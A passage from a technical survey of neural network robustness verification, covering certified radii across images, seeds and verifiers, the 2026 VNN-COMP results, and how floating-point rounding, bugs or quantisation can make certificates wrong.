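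As in the earlier comparison of Fast-Lin and CROWN, each proof rules out only one randomly chosen wrong class. When Weng and colleagues used the runner-up class instead, Fast-Lin's average proven radius on the MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons fell from 0.022 to 0.018. Training made a much bigger difference than the choice of verifier. Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 raised the runner-up average to 0.147, eight times as large, and increased the radius 13-fold on a four-layer network.

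Complete verifiers have since closed much of the gap on ordinary MNIST networks of moderate size. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, ran α,β-CROWN on a network with four layers of 256 neurons. It proved 518 of 926 images robust at ε = 0.03 and found counterexamples for 584 of the 926 at ε = 0.05, so the median robust radius on these images lies between 0.03 and 0.05.

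### How radii vary between images

The size of the proven ball can vary widely between images, which an average doesn't show. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, using a complete verifier on 12 ordinary MNIST networks. For up to 100 training and 100 test images per network, they searched 200 values of ε between 0.001 and 0.399 for the largest one at which the verifier could prove robustness. They call this value the critical ε.

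Plain bisection can stall while it waits for one hard query, so they ran two queries at once:

1. Choose two radii that divide the remaining range into three equal parts, and start the verifier on both.
2. If the larger radius yields a proof, cancel the query on the smaller one, which must also be robust.
3. If the smaller radius yields a counterexample, cancel the query on the larger one, which contains the same counterexample.
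4. Continue on the part of the range that is left.

This took 1.9 hours per image instead of 2.7 but used 25% more processor time. Timeouts or memory errors loosened the final answer for 61 of the 2,301 image-network pairs.

The ranking of two networks can depend on the chosen radius. At ε = 0.012, the network "net" was robust on all of its correctly classified training images, while "relu_4_1024" was robust on 93% of its own. At ε = 0.04, "net" was robust on only 49% and "relu_4_1024" on 66%.

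For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. The median radius and the standard deviation of the logarithms would then determine the network's verified accuracy at every radius. With a median of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, about 99% of the images would be robust at 0.012, half at 0.04 and 8% at 0.08. The average radius would be 0.045, because a few very robust images raise it above the median.

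The evidence that the radii follow a log-normal curve is modest. With about 100 images per network, the test can miss departures from that curve. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) found that approximate radii passed a test for a normal distribution on 25 networks and failed it on 9. Bosman and colleagues regard their result as contradicting this, but the two studies used different networks and different kinds of radius, and normal and log-normal curves look much alike when the radii vary little. For most of the adversarially trained networks that Bosman and colleagues tested, the radii did not fit a log-normal curve. On CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, complete verification took too long to give dependable distributions.

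Bosman, Münz and colleagues' other findings depend less on the exact shape of the distribution of radii. They detected no significant difference between training and test images, so a network's radii on its training data are a reasonable guide to its radii on new data. Images that are fragile for one network also tend to be fragile for others, though the relationship is loose. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Radii usually differed significantly between classes, so an average over all digits can hide a digit that is much easier to attack.

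### How radii vary between training runs

Retraining the same network with a different random seed can greatly change its verified accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed. All ten were about 99.4% accurate. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. At ε = 0.007, it proved the networks robust on an average of 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks.

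The radii themselves probably varied much less. The average share proven fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 percentage points for every 0.001. A network whose radii were all 0.001 larger would therefore score about 30 points higher at 0.007, so differences in radius of around 15% between seeds could explain the spread.

Le and Cao conclude that results in certified robustness are "likely unconvincing" because the improvements in 11 papers are smaller than the spread they measured. That conclusion is too strong for certified training, because their own networks had ordinary training and the fixed radius was in the steepest part of the curve. De Palma's repeated CC-Dist runs varied far less. Le and Cao's advice to report confidence intervals still makes sense, especially for networks with ordinary training.

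### Using several verifiers

Every radius that a sound verifier proves is valid, so a user can run several verifiers and keep the largest radius. This helps more when the tools succeed on different problems. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers at their default settings on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images per network and an hour per problem. The study took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

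The table shows results for ReLU networks at ε = 0.012. Each row covers 2,500 problems, and a problem counts as solved if it ends in either a proof or a counterexample.

| Hardware and dataset | Best tool | Second best | Solved by at least one tool | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU, MNIST | VeriNet, 1,799 | nnenum, 1,754 | 1,913 | 42 |
| CPU, CIFAR-10 | Neurify, 915 | VeriNet, 841 | 972 | 0 |
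| GPU, MNIST | α,β-CROWN, 2,247 | MN-BaB, 2,103 | 2,308 | 948 |
| GPU, CIFAR-10 | BaDNB, 2,332 | α,β-CROWN, 1,828 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

König concludes that the tools complement one another and that no single one represents the state of the art. The best tool changes from row to row, but within each row it solved, by itself, 94% to 99% of the problems that any tool solved. Splitting the hour equally between VeriNet and nnenum raised the number of MNIST problems solved from 1,799 to only 1,817. The main benefit of having several tools is therefore not having to know in advance which one suits a given network.

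Some of the differences have little to do with the mathematics. Neurify accepts images only in certain array formats, which explains most of its failures on MNIST. Many other failures came from undefined errors or unsupported layers. Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 problems that the GPU tools solved, 2,262 had counterexamples, so that row mostly measures how well the tools find attacks. BaDNB found 86 of the few proofs, and α,β-CROWN found 61.

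Marabou's advantage over the other four CPU tools grew with the radius. At ε = 0.012, it solved 20 MNIST problems that none of the others solved. Over nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, it solved 784 such problems.

König also reanalysed the 2022 verification competition, where α,β-CROWN solved nearly everything that the other GPU tools solved. That competition had only 17 networks for this kind of problem, and developers could tune their tools to those networks. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) had already published a version of the eight-tool study, so the software it tested is at least two years old and the ranking may have changed.

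### Radii by method

The next table lists radii from the whole range of methods. Each percentage is the share of images with a proof at the stated radius.

| Method | Network | Ball | Radius | Time per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | MNIST, 2 layers of 20 | L-infinity | 0.078 on average | over 10,000 times Fast-Lin's | exact, one rival class |
| CROWN | MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | L-infinity | 0.026 on average | 1.4 s | proof, one rival class |
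| CROWN | MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | L2 | 0.51 on average | 1.3 s | proof, one rival class |
| Complete verifier with parallel search | MNIST, relu_4_1024 | L-infinity | 0.04 for 66% | 3.5 CPU hours, averaged over 12 networks | proof |
| CROWN | CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | L-infinity | 0.0017 on average | 17 s | proof, one rival class |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR-10, trained with MTL-IBP | L-infinity | 2/255 (0.0078) for 66% | up to 1,000 s | proof |
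| SDP-CROWN | CIFAR-10, 65,546 neurons, trained for a small Lipschitz constant | L2 | 8/255 (0.031) for 63.5% | 73 s | proof |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10, 512 million parameters | L2 | 108/255 (0.42) for 55.8% | one run of the network | proof |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | L2 | 1 for 22.4% | one run of the network | proof |
| Randomised smoothing (Lei and colleagues) | ImageNet | L2 | 1 for 51.2% | 101 s | statistical, smoothed classifier only |

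*DualApp* (2022) points out that a certified radius depends on both the network and the verifier. Two radii can therefore be used to compare verifiers only if they are for the same network, images, rival classes and norm. Fast-Lin and CROWN meet this condition in the 2018 table, but no two methods in this table do.

The CIFAR-10 rows with percentages compare combinations of network, training and verifier, which is still useful for someone choosing a system. The two ImageNet rows can be compared in the same way if a small probability of error and many runs per prediction are acceptable. Averages can't be compared with percentages, because the averages leave out misclassified images, while the percentages from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet count them as failures. Radii can't be compared between datasets either, because a change of 0.3 leaves most handwritten digits readable but can ruin a small photograph.

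Rows with different norms can be compared by converting the radius from one norm to the other. LipNeXt's L2 radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an L-infinity radius of 1.95/255, so it has a proof at that radius for 55.8% of the images. The MTL-IBP network reaches 66% at almost the same radius, 2/255, but LipNeXt was not trained for the L-infinity norm. LipNeXt also has higher clean accuracy, though its training data included generated images. Converted to L2, the MTL-IBP network's certificate guarantees a radius of only 0.0078.

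### Small balls and real disturbances

Neither ball closely matches the changes that real images undergo. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel changes some pixels along its edges from black to white. The L-infinity distance is then close to 1, so even a certificate at 0.3 doesn't cover the shift. Changing a two-by-two patch of pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph by half the brightness range, in all three colours, moves the image by 1.73 in L2, about four times LipNeXt's radius in the table. An attacker who uses a sticker can also move an image outside a small ball.

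Requiring the same answer everywhere in a ball can also be too strict. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that real inputs don't come from an adversary and that practical networks are unlikely to meet a worst-case requirement. It proposes probabilistic robustness, which requires the answer to stay the same with at least a chosen probability over the inputs that occur in practice. Its algorithm uses abstract interpretation to enclose the regions where the network might fail, then samples from those regions to estimate the probability of failure.

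If every pixel changes by ε, up or down at random, the linear margin from the start of this section typically moves by ε times the length of w. In the worst case it moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 44 times as much on CIFAR-10. A network can therefore be robust to random noise even if it is fragile in the worst case. This argument doesn't apply to an attacker, who looks for the worst case however improbable it is, and it requires knowing how real inputs are distributed.

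The correct label is sometimes open to dispute inside the ball. A sloppy 0, for example, can turn into something a person might also read as a 6. Afzal and colleagues checked how often this happens by examining the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found at ε = 0.03 on one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network. They judged the network's new label defensible for 79 of 695 MNIST counterexamples (11.4%, although the paper also gives 12.86%) and 35 of 615 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (5.7%). Some images therefore fail the test unfairly, but about nine in ten MNIST counterexamples were real mistakes.

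This supports the usual defence of norm balls as a minimum requirement. A network whose classification changes after an imperceptible change to the image is unlikely to withstand a determined attacker. Robustness within the ball doesn't make the network safe against rotation, fog or stickers. The defence also depends on a small radius, because a larger ball contains more images whose correct label is open to dispute.

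A proven region can also extend further in some directions than in others. *VeNuS* (2022) argues that balls of uniform radius cannot capture complex robustness properties, so its system uses a verifier to find the directions in which a region can grow while the network stays robust.

A more general solution is to put the ball around the causes of a disturbance instead of the pixels. We write a function that turns a few parameters, such as brightness or camera angle, into an image, attach it to the front of the classifier, and verify the combined network on a ball of parameter values. Suppose the only disturbance in the running example is a drift t in the second input, so the input is (0, t). The function is then an affine layer with a single input, t. Since h1 + h2 = |t|, class A wins when |t| is below 1.2, which is twice the drift that the robust radius of 0.6 guarantees.

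Some disturbances need no new verification method. König notes that one benchmark in the 2022 competition reduced bias fields, which are smooth changes in brightness across an image, to an ordinary L-infinity ball. For changes that are harder to write down, researchers can use a generative network, which produces images from a short list of numbers. Chiu and colleagues argue for improving L2 verification partly because researchers commonly model changes in an image's content as L2 balls at the input of such a network.

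The certificate covers only images that the generative network can produce, so a generator that renders fog badly gives no guarantee for real fog. The verifier also has to bound the generator's neurons, which makes the problem larger. A radius in the generator's input does not correspond to a fixed distance in pixels, so it cannot be compared with the radii in the tables above.

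## What the verification competition shows

Most of the radii in the previous section come from separate studies, each with its own networks, computers and time limits. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs many verifiers on the same problems under the same rules. It grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020, according to its website. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026.

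### Rules and file formats

Each problem, or instance, has its own time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits normally add up to no more than six hours. The teams vote on the benchmarks, and those supported by at least half of the participants form the regular track. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had another six benchmarks with 245 instances.

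The networks are stored in ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained networks. The properties are written in the language VNN-LIB, and each lists the constraints that a counterexample must satisfy, as in the running example in the section on exact solvers. A tool returns "unsat" if it has proved that no counterexample exists, or "sat" if it has found one, which it must supply.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB couldn't express some properties, so designers sometimes had to build part of a property into the network. The LinearizeNN benchmark, for example, compares a network's output with a linear function of its input. Because the format couldn't relate outputs to inputs, the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. Daggitt (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, also criticises version 1.0 for its imprecise syntax and its reliance on ONNX, whose meaning is defined informally and keeps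 changing. Version 2.0 instead specifies the minimum that any network format must provide, and uses this to define what a property means. It also allows nonlinear constraints and properties that involve several networks. Ladner and colleagues report that every regular benchmark was available in version 2.0 in 2026.

Each team picks one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost about the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two have fewer processors and a graphics card. The scoring works as follows:

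1. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer costs 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing.
2. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points gets a score of 100, and the others get a proportional score. A negative total counts as zero.
3. The overall score is the sum over all benchmarks, so the maximum in the 2026 regular track was 2,400.

One wrong answer therefore cancels 15 correct ones. Tools get no extra points for speed as long as they finish in time. All benchmarks have equal weight, so a correct answer counts for more on a benchmark with fewer instances. It adds about 8 points to the overall score on cersyve, which has 12 instances about control systems, but less than 0.1 on safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances about sentence classification.

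### Scores, proofs and counterexamples in 2026

These are the results for the regular track:

| Place | Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
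| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 204 | 355 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 254 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN had the top score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Vibecheck finished 65 points behind. It lost 39 points on traffic-sign recognition alone, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. The same two tools led the extended track, with 600 and 574 points out of 600.

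Further down the ranking, the order depends heavily on the scoring rules. Bright, a new branch-and-bound verifier from the University of Kent, solved more instances than NNV and CORA but placed below both because it entered only 11 benchmarks. It averaged 91 points on those, compared with 60 for NNV on 19. The organisers counted 94 of NeuralSAT's answers as wrong, which reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks. If it had returned "unknown" in those cases, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third, ahead of PyRAT. Agate came last because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported.

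### A verifier written with an AI coding agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI model writes it. Vibecheck combines zonotopes, star sets, linear bounds with optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on the graphics card, which its developers think may be new.

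Vibecheck solved 98% as many instances as α,β-CROWN, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. Published methods are evidently described well enough for an AI agent directed by experts to turn them into a competitive verifier quickly. Bak already had long experience with nnenum and organising the competition. Earlier benchmarks and results are also public, so a new tool can be tested on thousands of instances before it enters.

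### What a basic tool can already solve

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple partly to find out which benchmarks have become too easy. It tries only a PGD attack, CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting, and it ran on the machine without a graphics card. It still placed ninth and solved 46% of all instances.

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the tools differ mainly in what they can prove. The 46% depends heavily on the safeNLP benchmark, which accounts for more than half of the instances SuperSimple solved. On the other 23 benchmarks together, it solved 32%.

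| Benchmark | Instances | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classification) | 150 | 120 | 121 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 21 | 25 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 28 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0 | 139 |

MalBeWare no longer distinguishes a leading verifier from a basic one. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks deliberately removed every image that CROWN could prove robust, which explains the zeros for those two.

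ReluSplitter makes old problems harder by rewriting the network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. One way to do this is to replace a neuron that is always on, with pre-activation z, by

t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z),

which always equals z. If t lies strictly between the neuron's bounds l and u, both new neurons are unstable, and a verifier that relaxes them separately loses precision. This stopped SuperSimple on most instances, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120.

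Those two tools both solved every instance in ten of the 24 benchmarks, so these ten don't show which tool is better. One of them is ACAS Xu, the set of aircraft networks on which Reluplex took hours or days in 2017. Three tools now solve all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN often needs only about two seconds. Another is SAT ReLU, which encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables in much the same way as the hardness proofs in the first section. Such problems are hard in the worst case, but random formulas of this size are evidently manageable, since four tools solved all 100 instances.

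### Changes since 2025

The 2025 regular track had 16 benchmarks, so its raw scores cannot be compared with those from 2026. The table also gives each score as a share of the maximum. The 2025 figures are the ones Kaulen and colleagues calculated without any numerical tolerance for counterexamples.

| Tool | 2025 score | Share of 1,600 | 2026 score | Share of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 98% | 2,344.0 | 98% |
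| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 95% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 89% | 1,725.5 | 72% |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 77% | 1,813.6 | 76% |
| CORA | 987.2 | 62% | 1,055.5 | 44% |
| NNV | 796.4 | 50% | 1,149.5 | 48% |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 46% | 489.3 | 20% |

Seven of the eight benchmarks added to the regular track came from the 2025 extended track, and some tools don't support them. A tool's share can therefore fall even if the tool didn't get worse.

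Even results on the same benchmark are a poor measure of progress. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026, but the 2026 selection of images may have been easier. NeuralSAT also solved more instances, 137 compared with 112, although the two competition reports list the same version of its code. α,β-CROWN's results barely changed on TinyImageNet (175 to 177) and on the vision transformers (125 to 123). Both reports suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

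The trend in methods is clearer. Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation on graphics cards, combined with branch and bound, and Ladner and colleagues made the same observation for 2026. Vibecheck and Bright, both new in 2026, use this combination, and NeuralSAT adds clause learning to it. PyRAT still uses zonotopes, but it also splits neurons, and its team switched from the processor-only machine in 2025 to one with a graphics card in 2026. The eight highest-placed tools in 2026 all ran on a machine with a graphics card.

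The runner-up was MN-BaB in 2022, according to that year's VNN-COMP page, then Marabou in 2023, NeuralSAT in 2024 and 2025, and Vibecheck in 2026. All four combine fast bounds with splitting into cases. Other methods still do well on some smaller problems. The star-set tools nnenum and NNV solved every instance of LinearizeNN and of a benchmark whose networks predict the remaining life of aircraft parts.

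### How large a network can be verified

Four of the image benchmarks show why there is no single answer. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results in 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
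| CIFAR-10, two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network and left more than a third undecided for the smallest ones. The VGG-16 instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. VGG-16 uses 3 × 3 filters, so one altered pixel can affect only a 3 × 3 patch of neurons per channel after the first layer and a 5 × 5 patch after the second. All other neurons in those layers keep fixed values, which makes the problem much smaller than the parameter count suggests. α,β-CROWN finished at least 14 of the 18 proofs in under 30 seconds. Ladner and colleagues don't give a radius for the instances that change the whole image, so these proofs don't establish that VGG-16 is verifiable at a useful L-infinity radius.

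The transformers are hard to verify despite their small size because attention multiplies neurons by one another and applies a softmax, and both operations are harder to relax than a ReLU. Their designers had already simplified them by using only two or three layers and replacing the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation. The radius is ε = 1/255, and the networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

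ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, received credit for proving all 200 transformer instances, which lowered α,β-CROWN's score on that benchmark from 100 to 61.5. ACT's result needs independent confirmation, because ACT proved only 35 instances on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127. The designers of the transformer benchmark had also removed nearly all images with counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed.

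The residual networks provide the best evidence on ordinary L-infinity balls, in which every pixel can change. The networks' developers used CROWN's bounds in training, and the radii date from the 2022 competition. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 76% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 86% of the TinyImageNet instances in which it found no counterexample. The benchmarks exclude easy images, so the proven share of all images would be higher.

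The sizes of these networks are uncertain. Zhou, Brix and colleagues gave 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters for what appear to be the same networks. The smaller figures come from the overview table in the 2026 report, which has at least one mistake elsewhere, listing no more than 308 inputs for an object detector whose images have 8,112 values.

With a time limit of minutes and one graphics card, current verifiers can therefore verify residual networks with millions of parameters against small changes to every pixel, if training has made those networks easy to verify. For transformers in which every pixel may change, the competition provides evidence only for networks with fewer than 100,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 instances in the cGAN benchmark, whose networks include vision transformers and have 500,000 to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. Parameter count is a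 poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Five tools solved every instance of TLLVerifyBench, whose networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs and mostly zero weights. None proved anything about the traffic-sign networks, which have fewer than two million parameters but use weights and activations restricted to 1 and −1.

Outside the competition, the largest certified network from 2026 described above is LipNeXt's, which has two billion parameters. Its L2 certificates depend on specially built layers, so the method doesn't apply to existing networks of ordinary design.

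### What the ranking leaves out

Each robustness instance in the competition fixes the radius in advance, so the scores don't measure the largest radius a tool can certify. A tool earns 10 points for a proof, even if it could have proved a ball twice as large, and the same 10 points for a counterexample. Ranking the tools by proofs alone would put NeuralSAT ahead of PyRAT and move n2v from eighth place to tenth.

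None of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses an L2 ball. The rankings therefore provide no evidence about SDP-CROWN, Lipschitz bounds or the other methods designed for L2. A tool that wins on boxes may do badly on L2 balls, as α-CROWN did in the L2 comparisons above. VNN-LIB 2.0 should make an L2 benchmark easier to create, since its nonlinear operations can express a limit on the sum of squared changes.

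A high ranking also doesn't guarantee that every claimed proof is valid. SobolBox infers from sampled inputs that a property holds, a method its developer calls unsound, yet it received full marks on LinearizeNN and TLLVerifyBench.

The scores reflect tools configured by their developers for the competition. Someone with a new network may not know which settings to use and could get much worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs without tuning, but the competition does not rank tools separately under default settings. The organisers list reducing tuning among their ideas for future years.

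Developers can also propose benchmarks that suit their own tools. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, some with collaborators, but the tool's lead comes from the other 17, where it scored the maximum of 1,700 points and Vibecheck scored about 1,633. On the team's seven, Vibecheck scored 646 and α,β-CROWN 644.

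## When a certificate is wrong

A sound method proves a statement about a mathematical network that computes with exact real numbers. Users rely on a program that runs on a particular chip. A reported proof can fail to hold for that program for three reasons:

- **Rounding.** Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the verifier and the network both make small arithmetic errors.
- **Bugs.** The verifier's code may not do what its method prescribes.
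- **A different model.** The network in use may differ from the one the verifier checked, for example because someone has compressed its weights.

All three come on top of the error probability that a smoothed classifier's certificate already allows for.

### How rounding changes an answer

Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. In the running example, the point (0.65, 0) gives h1 + h2 = 1.3, so class B beats class A's 1.2. Now suppose the network computes class B's score as 1,000 + 1.3 − 1,000, because two other neurons contribute constants that cancel. The result depends on the order of the additions:

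- From left to right, 1,000 + 1.3 is 1,001.3, which rounds to 1,001. Subtracting 1,000 leaves 1, and class A wins by 0.2.
- If the constants cancel first, the result is 1.3, and class B wins by 0.1.

A verifier that adds in the first order would certify the network as robust at ε = 0.7, but the network has a counterexample there if it adds in the second order. Real computers keep about seven digits in single precision and sixteen in double precision, so the errors are much smaller, but the order still affects the result. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* gives the example of 2⁻²⁴ + 1 − 1, which can equal 0 or 2⁻²⁴ in single precision, depending on the order. Software libraries choose the order for speed, and the choice varies between libraries and chips.

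In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found misclassified inputs inside balls that the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify had declared robust. They darkened MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, then searched near the worst point of each ball. They did this for five PyTorch implementations of convolution. Of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, 82 had a misclassified input inside the ball. One implementation, which uses a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them.

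Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so 82 out of 320 isn't an error rate for ordinary certificates. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so its loose bounds happened to leave a buffer. The buffer doesn't help against an attacker who also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN certified as robust and found counterexamples on all five implementations.

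In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks in which rounding errors change the output completely, much as in the four-digit example. MIPVerify wrongly certified these networks as robust over their whole input range with each of three solvers. An attacker could hide such a network inside an ordinary one as a backdoor. Changing the weights very slightly defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect others are possible. Rounding is therefore a bigger concern for someone who receives a network from an untrusted source than for someone who trained it.

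### Rounding outwards

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. In the four-digit example, 1,001.3 becomes the interval from 1,001 to 1,002, and subtracting 1,000 leaves the interval from 1 to 2, which contains the true value of 1.3. The upper end is above 1.2, so the verifier returns "unknown" instead of a false proof.

PyRAT rounds every operation this way, but Lemesle and colleagues note that this mode runs only on ordinary processors and that users can turn it off for speed. PyRAT's 2026 competition entry could also use a graphics card, and any bounds it computed there lacked this protection. Zombori and colleagues report that nnenum's developers knowingly accepted unreliable rounding for speed. alabsystems' *ny*, a newer verifier in early development, tracks rounding errors on graphics cards too, according to its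 developer.

PyRAT rounds outward, so its proof is valid for the real-number network. To cover the network in use, a verifier must also allow for that network's own rounding. Some verifiers do this for the straightforward way of computing a weighted sum, but Jia and Rinard warn that faster algorithms or lower-precision number formats can invalidate the result. They ask developers to state which implementations their proofs cover. An exact solver wouldn't remove this limitation, because its proof would hold only for a network that also computes exactly.

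Another option is to demand a larger margin. In the running example at ε = 0.59, the smallest margin is 0.02, so the certificate holds on any machine whose total error in the margin stays below 0.02. Such a limit on the error is hard to prove for a deep network, and without one a safety buffer is only a guess. Jia and Rinard reject proving ε = 0.1 and claiming 0.09999 because a network's weights can magnify the error.

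### When the checked network is not the one in use

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Suppose it rounds class A's score in the running example from 1.2 to 1.0, the nearest multiple of 0.5. The robust radius then falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so a certificate for radius 0.55 that is correct for the original network is false for the quantised version in use.

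Preprocessing can have the same effect without any change to the network. Image classifiers usually rescale pixels before the first layer. If the program divides every raw input by 0.5, a raw change of 0.3 becomes a change of 0.6 at the network's input, so a certified radius of 0.6 there guarantees a radius of only 0.3 for the raw data.

The remedy is to verify the quantised network together with its preprocessing. Quantisation can also remove the rounding problem. If every weight and activation is a multiple of a fixed step, and that step is large compared with any rounding error, the program can round each result back to the exact value. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach, but verification methods for such networks are less developed.

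### Counterexamples that work on only one machine

Checking a counterexample should be easy, since it only takes one run of the network. But Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs violated a property on one machine and not on another. The organisers had not noticed this in earlier years. They published two sets of results, one that required an exact violation on the evaluation machine and one that accepted a near miss of up to 10⁻⁶. Kaulen and colleagues give these counts of wrong or unsupported answers:

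| Tool | Exact violation required | Near misses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The organisers treat a claimed proof as wrong if another tool supplies an accepted counterexample. With the tolerance, they accepted more counterexamples, which contradicted more proofs. The totals confirm this explanation. SobolBox's accepted proofs fell by 382, from 1,122 to 740, and its wrong answers rose by the same number. The drop in accepted proofs also equals the rise in wrong answers for each of the other four tools.

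Some of the newly rejected proofs may still be correct. For example, an output of 0.9999995 doesn't refute a proof that the output stays below 1. SobolBox, whose "proofs" are based on samples, is an exception because 55 of its answers failed even under the strict rule. The choice of rule changed the ranking only by swapping NNV and nnenum.

For 2026 the organisers adopted a compromise, which Ladner and colleagues describe:

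1. The counterexample's input must satisfy the property's input constraints exactly.
2. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on an ordinary processor.
3. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any tool that claimed a proof.
4. If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool avoids the penalty, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof.

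This makes the verdicts reproducible. The reference program also rounds, however, so a borderline counterexample that it accepts may still fail elsewhere.

The 2026 counts for the regular track were:

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
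| ACT | 10 | distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These figures combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous than errors like Agate's corrupted counterexamples, which can't mislead anyone who checks them. The figures also leave out any false proof for which nobody found a counterexample, so a low count is only weak evidence that a tool is sound.

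### Test problems with known answers

To catch false proofs, testers need problems whose answers they know in advance. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made such problems by training networks to contain hidden counterexamples:

1. Pick a random point near the edge of a ball and assign it the wrong class.
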